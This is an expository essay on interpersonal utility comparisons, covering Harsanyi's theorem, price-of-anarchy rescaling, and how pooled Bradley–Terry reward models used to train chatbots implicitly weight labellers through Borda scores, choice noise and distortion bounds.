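The class also affects which outcomes count as fair. Shilov, Elokda and colleagues describe a road network in which 40 long-distance and 40 short-distance commuters share the last part of their journeys. With comparable units and equal weights, it makes no difference which commuters use the faster road there. With full comparability, the planner may give long-distance commuters priority because they have already spent longer in traffic.

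### When rescaling changes the verdict on a game

Engineers often judge a system of independent agents by its price of anarchy, the highest possible total reward divided by the total in the worst equilibrium. A ratio of 1 means letting the agents act independently loses no reward. Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, show that rescaling one player's payoffs can change this ratio. Their figures fit a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other player gets 1.

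| Player 1, player 2 | Original payoffs | Total | Player 1's payoffs tripled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3, 3 | **6** | 9, 3 | 12 |
| Cooperate, defect | 1, 4 | 5 | 3, 4 | 7 |
| Defect, cooperate | 4, 1 | 5 | 12, 1 | **13** |
| Defect, defect | 2, 2 | 4 | 6, 2 | 8 |

Both players defect in equilibrium whichever units we use. Tripling player 1's payoffs raises the price of anarchy from 6/4 = 1.5 to 13/8 = 1.625. The highest total also no longer comes from mutual cooperation but from player 1 exploiting player 2. The incentives a planner would design to produce the best outcome therefore depend on the units. If we multiply the players' payoffs instead of adding them, mutual cooperation is best in both cases, and the ratio of the best product to the equilibrium product stays at 9/4.

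Ratios can also change when the same constant is added to every outcome's total cost, even though this doesn't affect which outcome is best. Shilov, He and colleagues (2025), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy*, consider a road that every driver must use before choosing a route. Suppose the drivers' total cost is 40 in equilibrium and 30 at best, which gives a ratio of 1.33. Including the access road's unavoidable cost of 100 lowers the ratio to 140/130, or about 1.08, although no driver behaves differently. In the paper's case study of Zurich, the same road tolls could look substantially more or less efficient, depending on what was assumed about the comparability of drivers' costs.

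### Harsanyi's theorem and its critics

Harsanyi's theorem seems to offer a way around the impossibility, because it derives a sum from assumptions about preferences alone. Without the assumption that society treats people symmetrically, the theorem gives a weighted sum. For any utility functions u₁, …, uₙ that represent the individuals, society's utility function is

W = a₁u₁ + … + aₙuₙ + b.

Society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone is, so W can depend only on people's expected utilities. Mixing lotteries averages W and the individual utilities in the same way, so W must be a weighted sum of those utilities plus a constant. Stronger Pareto conditions ensure that the weights can be positive.

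Sen and Weymark object that these weights have no meaning separate from the utilities. Doubling u₂ and halving a₂ leaves W unchanged, so a weight of 2 on Ben may mean that society cares more about him or that we wrote his utilities in large units, which make the numbers small. Weymark (2012), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*, therefore describes Harsanyi's results as derivations of "weighted utilitarian" rules. The theorem also takes society's preferences as given. A designer who knows only Ana's and Ben's preferences can choose any positive weights, and the resulting society will satisfy all the assumptions.

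Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, accepts this objection and points out that the sum of utilities derived separately for each person is not well-defined. But she defends Harsanyi against another objection, which concerns a single person. Ana's choices between lotteries give the ring road a utility of 0.6, but her well-being there might be 0.36 or 0.8 on the same scale from 0 to 1, depending on her attitude to risk. Adding up utilities would then differ from adding up well-being. Greaves replies that before decision theory, words like "well-being" probably had no precise numerical meaning, so Harsanyi was entitled to give them one. If Greaves is right, choices between lotteries can settle how large Ana's gains are relative to one another, but not how they compare with Ben's.

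Sen also objected that the weights in Harsanyi's theorem can depend on the utility functions we start from, whereas a utilitarian fixes the weights in advance. Mongin answers this by considering a rule that must produce a ranking for every possible set of von Neumann–Morgenstern utility functions. If the rule satisfies independence and the indifference condition, and society's preferences always satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, then one set of weights, unique up to a common scale factor, works for every case.

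This version of the theorem does not determine the scales either. It treats u₂ and 2u₂ as different inputs, even though they describe the same preferences, so someone has to decide which one represents Ben. Mongin proves that if society's ranking depends only on people's utilities, requiring that ranking to satisfy the independence axiom for lotteries is equivalent to requiring unit comparability. Assuming that society's ranking satisfies independence therefore already assumes that utility differences can be compared between people.

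### Scales revealed by society's preferences

Mononen's *Observable Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* shows that the weights and utilities can often be separated if society's preferences do not satisfy the expected-utility axioms. Mononen credits Diamond with an example of why society might have such preferences. Suppose society is indifferent between the motorway, which gives Ana 1 and Ben 0, and the river road, which gives Ana 0 and Ben 1. Under expected utility, society must also be indifferent between either route and a coin flip between them. But the coin flip gives both passengers an equal chance of getting 1, so society might reasonably prefer it.

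Mononen studies societies that calculate several weighted averages of people's utilities and use the lowest. A simple example is

W = (1 − θ) × (lowest utility) + θ × (average utility),

where θ is between 0 and 1. If θ = 1, society uses the plain average, and if θ = 0, it considers only the worst-off person.

We can see how this reveals a scale by plotting Ana's utility against Ben's, both in arbitrary units, and drawing lines through points that society considers equally good. If θ is below 1, each line has a corner where Ana and Ben are equally well off, because which of them is worse off changes there. Suppose one corner is at 0.2 for Ana and 0.4 for Ben, and another is at 0.5 and 1. Moving from the first to the second must benefit both equally, so 0.3 of Ana's units equal 0.6 of Ben's, and halving Ben's numbers puts both people on the same scale. If θ = 1, the lines are straight, and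 their slope gives only the product of Ben's weight and scale, relative to Ana's.

Assuming that people's utilities can vary independently, Mononen proves a necessary and sufficient condition for the preferences in this family to determine the weights, and the utilities up to a common scale and offset. The condition is that every transfer of utility from one person to another changes society's welfare in at least some situations. Weighted utilitarianism fails this condition because a loss to Ana and a suitable gain to Ben cancel in every situation.

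The result is a good reply to the claim that social preferences can never reveal comparisons between people. It doesn't help a designer who has only individual data, since the corners are in society's preferences. It also recovers only the comparison that society already makes, so if a society undervalued Ben's gains by half, the corners would appear in the wrong places and we would infer the wrong scale. A designer committed to the sum cannot use the method, because it fails when society ranks outcomes by the sum.

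### Is the scale a measurement or an ethical choice?

Since individual data don't determine the scale, we might conclude that there is nothing to measure and that choosing a scale is purely an ethical decision. Shilov, Elokda and colleagues allow for such decisions, noting that politics, social agreements and public sentiment can guide the choice of comparability. For example, a traffic planner may count a minute of delay equally for everyone because everyone has 24 hours in a day. The planner can defend this as equal treatment without claiming that the delay is equally unpleasant for everyone.

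This view lets people debate how much influence Ben should have without first agreeing on how strongly he feels, because his scale and weight affect the decision only through their product. It also prevents a designer from presenting a convention, such as making everyone's values run from 0 to 1, as a discovery about people.

The main difficulty is that some comparisons seem to depend on facts. If Ben needs the fast route to reach a hospital and Ana simply likes the view from another road, most people would say that the route matters more to Ben. If they learned that his appointment was tomorrow, they would change their minds without changing their ethical principles. A defender of the ethical view can reply that the appointment matters because of an ethical principle that gives priority to medical needs. That reply works well for needs that people can list in advance, but it is less convincing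 when two people have the same injury and one is in much more pain.

The invariance argument doesn't settle this dispute, because it shows only that separate choice data can't determine the scale, and other evidence might. Greaves recounts that Sen was willing to rely on introspection when comparing people's welfare. Stricter critics would accept only measurable quantities. To use any other evidence, such as a facial expression or the time someone takes to decide, we have to assume how it relates to a common unit, and choice data can't test that assumption. We can criticise a designer's assumption as unfair if the scale is an ethical choice, but if the scale is also a matter of fact, an assumption meant to be fair can still be wrong about how much Ben stands to lose.

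## How one reward model fitted to everyone weighs people

Chatbot developers rarely infer a separate reward function for each labeller. They usually pool everyone's comparisons and fit a single Bradley–Terry model, as if one person had made all the choices. They then don't have to decide how many of Ben's units equal one of Ana's. But when labellers disagree, the fitted reward must still favour one answer over the other, so the pooled model implies interpersonal comparisons that nobody has stated.

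Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe a company that trains a chatbot to help with college applications. The company asks its customers, most of whom come from high-income families, whether they want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. The majority gains slightly, but low-income students lose information they need to work out how to pay for college.

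### Ranking by average win rate

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a single reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons ranks answers by their Borda scores, which are named after a voting rule. An answer's Borda score is the chance that a random labeller prefers it to an answer drawn at random from the comparison options, where drawing the answer itself counts as a tie. The theorem assumes unlimited data and a model that can give each answer its own reward.

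Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the key identity back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and give a short proof. Let P(y, z) be the share of choices between y and z that go to y, and let r be the fitted reward. At the minimum of the training loss, no small change in r(y) can lower the loss, which requires

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y, z).

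The right-hand side is the Borda score of y. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda score has a higher reward. The model has to predict each answer's average win rate correctly, but it can be wrong about individual pairs.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of labeller, both with β = 1.

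| Answer | Reward, type 1 | Reward, type 2 | Average reward | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | – | 49.8% | 57.5% | **52.4%** |
| B | 1 | 9 | **5** | 50.2% | – | 52.0% | 50.7% |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 42.5% | 48.0% | – | 46.8% |

Answer B has the highest average reward and wins a majority of comparisons against each of the others. The pooled model still ranks A first, because A beats C more often than B does. It predicts that A beats B about 52% of the time, although labellers choose B slightly more often than A. Halving β for both types puts B first without changing anyone's rewards.

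The ranking also depends on how often each answer appears in the data. If A and B are equally common, the pooled model ranks B first when C makes up 2% of the answers and A first when C makes up 4%. A developer could move A into first place by generating a few more near-copies of C, which is nobody's favourite. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to answers with many close neighbours, but the developer must then decide which answers count as close.

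To see how often this matters, Shirali and colleagues estimated rewards for political groups from 1,519 questions in Pew Research Center surveys. For 306 questions, changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking, and for 136 it could change the top option. For half of those 306, shifting less than 23% of the sampling probability between options was enough to change the ranking.

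### Ranks in place of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that when labellers never make mistakes, the Borda score averages people's percentiles instead of their rewards. If Ana ranks an answer above 80% of the options, it gets 0.8 from her, however much or little she cares. The score therefore implicitly gives the same weight to moving an answer up one place in anyone's ranking.

In the shared car, Ana and Ben rank the three routes in opposite orders, so each route has a Borda score of 50%. The routes would still tie if Ben valued the ring road at 0.1 instead of 0.6, or if we multiplied all his rewards by 100.

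Averaging percentiles limits the influence of people with extreme preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this hurts the low-income students in their example, but that catering to the most extreme minority could also be dangerous. Pooling can also favour a compromise over options with a higher average reward. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users give long, medium and short summaries rewards of 4, 1 and 0, another third give 0, 1 and 4, and the rest give 0, 1 and 0. Long and short summaries both average 1.33 and medium ones average 1, yet with β = 1 the medium summary beats each of the others 50.3% of the time. One Bradley–Terry model reproduces all these win rates exactly, so even a perfect fit to pooled data does not show that its rewards match the average rewards.

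Pooling ranks options by average reward in some populations. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for noise-free choices when people's deviations from the average are independent across options and have the same distribution for every option, though some unusual distributions are exceptions. The Pell Grant example doesn't meet the same-distribution condition because people differ far more about the grant than about other content.

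### Decisive people count for less

*The Sign Estimator* derives the weight that pooling gives each person when choices are noisy. Suppose person i's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features, such as length and politeness, and call the list of weights θᵢ. Let X be the difference between two answers' features. The difference in reward is θᵢ·X (each weight times its feature difference, added up), so with β = 1 for everyone, person i chooses the first answer with probability σ(θᵢ·X). The pooled fit looks for one list of weights, θ̂, and at the minimum of its loss

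E[σ(θ̂·X)X] = E[σ(θᵢ·X)X],

where the left side averages over pairs of answers and the right side over pairs and people. This is the earlier condition on average win rates, applied to features.

Now assume that X follows a normal distribution with mean zero and an invertible covariance matrix Σ. Stein's lemma, a consequence of integration by parts, says that E[σ(θ·X)X] = E[σ′(θ·X)]Σθ for any θ, where σ′ is the slope of the logistic function. Applying it to both sides and cancelling Σ gives

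E[σ′(θ̂·X)]θ̂ = average over people of wᵢθᵢ, with wᵢ = E[σ′(θᵢ·X)].

The factor in front of θ̂ is positive, so it does not affect the ranking. The pooled model therefore ranks answers by a weighted sum of people's rewards, where person i has weight wᵢ. The slope σ′ equals p(1 − p), where p is the person's chance of choosing the first answer. This is the variance of the choice, scored as 1 or 0. The slope is 0.25 for someone who picks at random and close to 0 for someone whose choice is nearly certain.

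For example, if the gaps between a person's rewards have a standard deviation of 1, her weight is 0.207. If they have a standard deviation of 10, her weight is 0.039. Because her rewards are also ten times as large, her pull on the fitted model still rises, but only from 0.207 to 0.39. *The Sign Estimator* states that this pull falls to zero for people with very strong preferences, but the formula implies that it levels off at about 0.40, so these people still influence the fit, but strengthening their preferences further barely changes it.

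The same paper gives an example with two types of user. A chatbot can give a particular answer or an alternative that is worth 0 to everyone (itself a calibration assumption). The answer is worth +1 to 70% of users and −10 to the other 30%, so its average reward is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−10) = −2.3, and the alternative is better on average. The first group chooses the answer 73% of the time and the second almost never does, so the pooled win rate is 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.00005, or about 51%. The fitted reward is therefore slightly positive, at 0.05, and the chatbot gives the answer. If the answer were worth −1,000 to the minority, the average would be −299.3, but the win rate would still be 51%. These averages assume that both groups choose equally noisily. If the minority chose less noisily, a smaller loss could produce the same data.

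Because the weights wᵢ are always positive, the pooled model respects unanimous preferences when feature differences are normally distributed. This does not hold for all data. Micha (2025), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, reports that when the fitted reward must be a weighted sum of features, a pooled Bradley–Terry model can rank one answer below another even though every labeller prefers the first. Halpern and colleagues explain that one list of weights has to fit all the comparisons at once, so the model can get a unanimous pair wrong in order to fit others better. Micha describes a different rule that always respects unanimity and follows the majority on every pair whenever some reward function of the allowed form can do so.

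### The sign estimator

The sign estimator replaces the usual training loss with the number of wrong predictions. It selects the reward function whose ranking agrees with the most labels, so the result depends on which option the majority prefers in each comparison and does not depend on the model's confidence.

Let t be the average reward gap between two answers (first minus second), and let ε be the amount by which a person's own gap differs from t. The first answer's win rate is E[σ(t + ε)], which increases with t. If positive and negative deviations of the same size are equally common, the win rate at t = 0 is exactly 50%, because σ(ε) + σ(−ε) = 1. The first answer then wins a majority exactly when its average reward is higher. This symmetry holds for the normally distributed preferences that economists often use to model differences between consumers.

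A standard pooled fit can be wrong even when the assumption holds. Suppose half of users give two features the weights 2 and −1, and the other half give them 0 and 1. The average weights are 1 and 0, so the second feature should not matter. If the feature differences are independent and normal with variance 1, wᵢ is 0.141 for the first group, which is more decisive, and 0.207 for the second. The pooled weights are then proportional to 0.28 and 0.07, about 13° away from the direction of the average. With enough data, the sign estimator recovers the right direction.

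Symmetry fails in the case with 70% at +1 and 30% at −10, because the deviations from the average are +3.3 and −7.7. The answer wins 51% of comparisons, so the sign estimator recommends it too, even though its average is −2.3. The majority's preference matches the sign of the average only if the minority's losses don't outweigh the majority's gains, and the symmetry assumption excludes cases where they do.

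*The Sign Estimator* tests the method on 200 simulated personas, each based on a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. The researchers gave each persona's survey summary to the language model GPT-4o-mini and recorded how likely the persona was to prefer each answer in 43,834 pairs. They fitted a list of weights to each persona and treated the average of these lists as the true weights. Compared with a standard pooled fit, the sign estimator reduced the angle between the inferred and true weights from 63.2° to 41.6°, and disagreement about which answer was better from 11.6% to 8.2%. When the researchers raised the variance of the differences between personas twelvefold, the sign estimator reduced disagreement from 18.2% to 11.2%.

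The personas did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the improvement doesn't require it to hold exactly. But the researchers fitted every persona's rewards with β = 1, so the average they treated as the truth is itself measured in units of choice noise.

### What anonymous comparisons leave open

Separate data on each person don't determine that person's scale, and pooled data don't determine the average reward, even when everyone has the same known β. In the two-type case, the average was −2.3 and the win rate was 51.2%. A population in which everyone valued the answer at +0.047 would have the same win rate but a positive average. If each person makes only one choice, no amount of data can distinguish these populations. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average reward from such data if choices are noise-free, and Shirali and colleagues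 prove the same for any continuous model of choice.

*Position*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that pooled comparisons cannot determine both the size of each subgroup and its members' preferences. In a simulation of two groups with opposing preferences over five attributes, a model fitted to the pooled data had weights close to zero. Its mean squared error was 0.008 for the population's overall choices, but 0.06 to 0.07 for choices within each group. The paper proposes that developers disclose who belongs to each subgroup, report estimates for each one, measure what the data leave undetermined and test how their conclusions depend on the assumed mixture of groups.

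Linking choices made by the same person helps show whether people differ in what they value. If each person compares the two answers twice, people who all value the answer at +0.047 give the same response both times about 50% of the time. People in the two-type population do so 72% of the time, because the minority almost always repeats its choice. This test requires fresh judgements, since people who remember their first response may repeat it.

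*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a theorem that finding hidden types of labeller requires rankings of three or more answers, which contain several linked comparisons by one person. Halpern and colleagues cite results showing that two comparisons per person are enough under certain structural conditions. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) studies how many repeated comparisons each user must make on each task before we can rank language models by average utility.

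With richer data, unanimous choices reveal the sum of rewards. Suppose a person of each type compares the same two answers, and let Δᵢ be the reward gap for type i. With β = 1, the odds that type i prefers the first answer are exp(Δᵢ). Multiplying these odds gives

chance that all prefer the first / chance that all prefer the second = exp(Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ).

Shirali and colleagues use this to train a chatbot on the average reward without fitting a separate model to each type. They also prove that with more than three types, any training loss that reliably recovers the average reward from the choices alone must discard every comparison on which the types disagree. In an experiment with three simulated types who preferred different lengths, training on unanimous labels raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. Unanimity becomes rare as the number of types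 grows, so the method then requires collecting many comparisons for each one it can use.

### How much the average can suffer

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility a method can lose. They define the method's distortion as the highest average utility available divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case over possible populations. A distortion of 1 means the method loses none. They assume that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same β.

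These assumptions provide much of the basis for comparing utilities between people. A shared β puts utility differences in common units, and the range from 0 to 1 limits how much anyone can gain or lose. Distortion is a ratio, like the price of anarchy, so it also needs a fixed zero.

If each person makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

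This ratio is 1.08 for β = 1 and about β/2 when β is large. For example, suppose β = 10 and 1% of users value one special answer at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the remaining 99% value the special answer at 0 and every other answer at 0.002. Users then split 50–50 on every pair of answers, so the special answer can't be identified from the data. Its average utility is 0.010, five times the 0.002 of the others. If there are many answers, a method can do little better than guess, so it usually picks one with an average utility of 0.002.

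Nash learning from human feedback attains this bound. Instead of fitting a reward, it trains a policy that no rival policy beats more than half the time, judged by how often people prefer one policy's answers to the other's. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that this matches an older voting rule, Fishburn's maximal lotteries. For two utilities u and v between 0 and 1, Gölz and colleagues use the inequality

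σ(β(u − v)) − ½ ≤ (β/4)u − (σ(β) − ½)v.

Let U be the average utility of the Nash policy and U\* that of the best policy. The best policy cannot beat the Nash policy more than half the time, so averaging the inequality gives 0 ≤ (β/4)U − (σ(β) − ½)U\*. Therefore U\*/U is at most (β/4)/(σ(β) − ½), which equals the lower bound.

The standard approach of fitting a pooled reward model and then training a chatbot on it does worse. If training can move the chatbot any distance from its reference version, the approach's worst-case distortion is at least about β for large β and at most of order β². If that distance is limited, the distortion can grow exponentially in β. Suppose β = 10, one user in 5,000 values answer b at 1 and answers a and c at 0, and everyone else values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. Both a and b nearly always lose to c, but b beats it 0.025% of the time and a only 0.022%. If almost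 all the comparisons involve c, the pooled model therefore gives b a higher reward than a. Suppose also that the reference chatbot almost never produces c, and the limit only lets training shift probability between a and b. The chatbot then learns to produce b, whose average utility is 0.0002, instead of a, whose average utility is 0.1.

Gölz and colleagues also show that the loss can be unbounded if the two answers in each comparison are not drawn independently. They point out that the same problem could affect Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, because it also fits one Bradley–Terry model to everyone's votes and shows new and highly ranked models more often.

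*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, attributes the exponential loss to a mismatch between the answers in the comparison data and those the reference chatbot produces, not simply to disagreement among users. In a representative case of standard training with a cap on extreme rewards, the distortion grows roughly in proportion to βB, where B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparison data and its frequency in the chatbot's output. Without a mismatch, the distortion is at most proportional to β, which is optimal up to a constant factor. The paper's lay summary describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. A developer can therefore avoid the exponential loss by collecting comparisons between answers that the reference chatbot produces, although some loss remains possible because pooled choices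 do not determine the average.

### Stating the weights openly

A developer could instead infer rewards for each person or type and then choose how to combine them. Bradley–Terry data leave a constant in each type's reward undetermined, so the combination gives a well-defined target only if adding a different constant to each type's rewards doesn't change the ranking of answers. Shirali and colleagues conclude that, under mild regularity conditions, the combination must be affine, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant. (An increasing function of such a sum would give the same ranking.) This excludes maximising the reward of the worst-off type or the product of rewards, because both depend on the undetermined constants.

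Their proof changes only the offsets and treats each type's scale as known, so it doesn't provide the common scale needed for a sum. Shirali and colleagues favour equal weights for all users, but also call the choice of combination a social and policy question.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) compares weighting people explicitly with pooling their labels to fit one reward model. It shows that if labels are noise-free and each person supplies the same share of the labels on every question, pooling has the same expected effect as a random dictatorship. If Ana supplies 60% of the labels and Ben 40%, each does as well on average as if a lottery gave Ana full control with probability 0.6 and Ben with probability 0.4. Their influence depends on their share of the labels, regardless of how much they care.

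Nobody can gain from misreporting under a random dictatorship, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that labellers may gain by misreporting when a chatbot optimises the Borda score. The results differ because the system Wojtowicz and colleagues consider uses the fitted reward to choose between two options with Bradley–Terry probabilities, while the one Siththaranjan and colleagues consider always picks the answer with the highest score.

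The planner in Wojtowicz and colleagues' model chooses an explicit weight vᵢ for each person i and computes v₁θ₁ + … + vₙθₙ. The planner can also limit how much any person or group loses. This makes the ethical decision visible, but each θᵢ comes from a Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, so it is still in units of that person's choice noise.

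## Calibrating by choice noise

A designer who wants to add up people's rewards needs a common unit. The Bradley–Terry model supplies one if we assume that everyone has the same choice precision β. Under that assumption, if Ana and Ben each pick their higher-reward answer 73% of the time, the gap in reward is the same size for both. This is a calibration assumption, because it puts different people's rewards on one scale and their choices don't imply it. Developers make it, usually without saying so, whenever they fit a Bradley–Terry model to each person with β = 1 and add up the results.

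Choices determine only the product of precision and reward, so such a fit gives βᵢrᵢ for person i, and the total, β₁r₁ + β₂r₂ + …, weights each person's reward by their precision. Suppose the values from 0 to 1 that we gave Ana and Ben in the shared car are already in a common unit, but Ana's β is 3 and Ben's is 6. The fitted rewards for the motorway, the ring road and the river road are then 3, 1.8 and 0 for Ana, and 0, 3.6 and 6 for Ben. The totals are 3, 5.4 and 6, so the car takes the river road, although the ring road has the highest true total. This mistake happens whenever one passenger is more than 1.5 times as precise as the other.

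In a large group, differences in precision can cancel out. If Δᵢ is the gap between two options for person i, then

average of βᵢΔᵢ = (average β) × (average Δ) + covariance of β and Δ.

If precision is unrelated to what people want, the covariance is zero and the fitted rewards rank the options correctly. The designer of a large system therefore does not need to assume that everyone is equally precise. But precise and imprecise people may well want different things. Experts, for instance, may judge more consistently than beginners and also have different tastes.

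Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, defines β as the rationality of a "teacher", a person who gives feedback, and sets it to 1 when fitting a reward function to each annotator. In the proposed system, each function ranks the candidate answers and a voting rule picks the winner, so the functions are never added up. Neither a person's precision nor the strength of their feelings affects how much their vote counts. The experiment with simulated personas in *The Sign Estimator*, by contrast, averages rewards fitted in this way.

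### Just-noticeable differences

The economist Francis Edgeworth proposed a similar unit in 1881, when he wrote that "Just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable." Argenziano and Gilboa (2018) give his idea a modern form in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, starting from the just-noticeable difference, the smallest increase in a stimulus that a person can detect with some fixed probability, usually 75%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person picks the better option 75% of the time when the gap in reward is (log 3)/β, or about 1.1/β. Measuring everyone's rewards in just-noticeable differences is therefore the same as giving everyone the same β.

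The choice of 75% makes no difference if everyone's noise is logistic, because another threshold would change everyone's unit by the same factor. It matters if the shape of the noise differs between people. If Ana's noise is logistic and Ben's is normal, matching their units at 99.9% instead of 73% changes the ratio between their units by a factor of about 1.4.

Argenziano and Gilboa borrow their model of choice from the psychologist Duncan Luce. Someone who can't taste a single grain of sugar will be indifferent between n and n + 1 grains in their coffee for every n, but not between no sugar and a spoonful. Luce allows for this by assuming that a person prefers x to y only if u(x) − u(y) is greater than a threshold δ. Multiplying u and δ by the same positive number changes no choices, so we can set δ to 1 and measure u in just-noticeable differences.

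To combine people's preferences, Argenziano and Gilboa assume an axiom called Consistency. If two allocations differ only in what Ana gets, society prefers one to the other exactly when Ana does. Society has its own threshold, δ₀, for differences in total welfare W. If Ana's utility rises by slightly more than her threshold δ_A, society must prefer the change, and if it rises by δ_A or less, society must be indifferent. Since W is continuous, a rise of exactly δ_A must increase W by exactly δ₀. The same is true of Ben, however well off Ana is. For allocations that are whole numbers of just-noticeable differences apart, it follows that

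W = constant + δ₀(u_A/δ_A + u_B/δ_B + …).

The axiom thus produces both the sum and the weights. Argenziano and Gilboa show that society could weight people's just-noticeable differences unequally, or use a rule that isn't a sum, if it weren't required to ignore whatever the affected person can't notice.

Argenziano and Gilboa conclude that choice data alone are enough to compare people's utilities. This is consistent with the invariance argument because the comparison also depends on an axiom, Consistency. Ben's choices reveal how many just-noticeable differences separate two options for him, but it follows from Consistency that each of them counts as much as one of Ana's. Argenziano and Gilboa describe the axiom as "one person, one jnd". Someone who thinks Ben's should count double can reject it, and no choice that Ana or Ben makes would prove them wrong.

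The economist Yew-Kwang Ng had derived the same weights in 1975 from a different axiom, which requires society to approve a change if at least half the people strictly prefer it and nobody strictly prefers the opposite. Argenziano and Gilboa object that this would let society take a cent from Ana, who doesn't notice, to give Ben a gain that he does notice. Consistency doesn't justify such schemes because it covers only changes that affect one person.

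### Noticing and caring

The best argument for this unit is that it agrees with many comparisons people already make. A disabled driver may notice every extra 100 metres from the parking space to the door, while another driver hardly notices them, so measuring in this unit favours giving the disabled driver the nearer space. It also supports progressive taxation. Ten cents' worth of bread makes a noticeable difference to someone who is starving, but a person who consumes $500 worth of goods a day is unlikely to notice a 501st dollar. Argenziano and Gilboa argue that we can derive such judgements from facts about perception instead of assuming them.

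Argenziano and Gilboa also discuss a case where the unit gives an unattractive answer. Two people are to share a fine bottle of wine and an ordinary one. The connoisseur perceives more differences between the wines than the other person does, so the sum is highest when the connoisseur gets the fine wine. They reply that the second person could learn to appreciate wine by drinking it. In their two-period model, reaching the highest total may require giving this person some of the fine wine early on, so that both can enjoy it later.

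This is a good reply if the unfairness comes from unequal opportunities to learn, but it doesn't help a person who will never learn. It still treats a finer palate as a greater capacity to benefit, though people can discriminate finely without feeling strongly. Suppose Ben, a taxi driver, can predict journey times to the minute. He reliably picks the quicker route even when he barely cares about the difference. Ana will lose her job if she is late again, but she misjudges traffic and often picks the slower route. Her choices look noisy, so a designer who assumes equal noise will infer that speed matters less to her than to Ben. A defender could say that Edgeworth meant perceptible differences in pleasure, and Ana would certainly feel one if she lost her job. But a reward model is fitted to choices, which also depend on what people know and how carefully they decide.

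### The two-type example with unequal noise

The choice of unit can determine whether a reward model has made a mistake. In the earlier example from *The Sign Estimator*, the pooled model recommended an answer that 70% of users mildly liked and 30% strongly disliked, although the alternative was better on average. Suppose instead that the minority values the answer at only −1 but is ten times as precise as the majority.

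| | Equal noise | Minority ten times as precise |
|---|---|---|
| Majority: reward, β | +1, 1 | +1, 1 |
| Minority: reward, β | −10, 1 | −1, 10 |
| Majority chooses the answer | 73% | 73% |
| Minority chooses the answer | 0.005% | 0.005% |
| Average reward | −2.3 | +0.4 |

Every user behaves identically in the two columns, so even unlimited data on each person couldn't distinguish one column from the other. A developer who fitted a separate model to each person and averaged the results would get −2.3 in both columns, and would wrongly reject the pooled model's recommendation in the right-hand one.

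The recommendation is correct if the minority's loss is less than 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, which requires the minority to be more than 4.3 times as precise as the majority. Whether the pooled model erred therefore depends on how much people's noise really differs.

### Choice experiments on scale

Economists have studied this question for decades, mostly in experiments where people choose between hypothetical products or services. They call the precision of a person's choices the "scale" of the model, because more precise choices lead to larger fitted weights on every attribute, such as price or quality.

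*The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (Fiebig, Keane and colleagues, 2007) analyses ten such experiments on medical tests, mobile phones, pizza delivery, holidays and charge cards. Each person made 4 to 32 choices, each among two to four options described by 6 to 18 attributes. The paper compares models in which a common factor can scale all of a person's weights up or down with models in which people differ only in their weights on particular attributes. In all ten datasets, a model with the common factor scored best on two statistical criteria that penalise extra parameters.

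In one experiment, Ashkenazi Jews, who are more likely than most people to carry the gene for Tay–Sachs disease, chose whether to be tested for it, for cystic fibrosis, for both or for neither. In the most flexible model, a person at the 90th percentile of scale had weights 57% above the average, while a person at the 10th percentile had weights 46% below it, so the first person's weights were about 2.9 times as large as the second's. But this ratio changes a lot when it is calculated from the estimates for simpler models, which allow less to vary.

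| What can differ between people | Ratio of scale, 90th to 10th percentile |
|---|---|
| Scale only | about 15 |
| Scale and general liking for each option | about 4.6 |
| Scale, liking for each option and weight on each attribute | about 2.9 |

When a model can't represent differences in taste, some of them appear in its estimates as differences in scale. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, show that this problem is general. Hikers who value warm huts, for example, also tend to value easy trails. If a model can represent weights that rise and fall together only through a common scaling factor, its estimate of how much scale varies will include this pattern. A more general model can estimate a correlation between every pair of weights, but not how much of each correlation comes from scale. Hess and Train conclude that published claims to have separated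 scale from taste are wrong.

Hess and Rose reach the same conclusion in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?* and explain why models with a scaling factor often fit better. Multiplying a random scale by random tastes gives the weights a more flexible distribution, which can improve the fit whether or not people differ in their noise.

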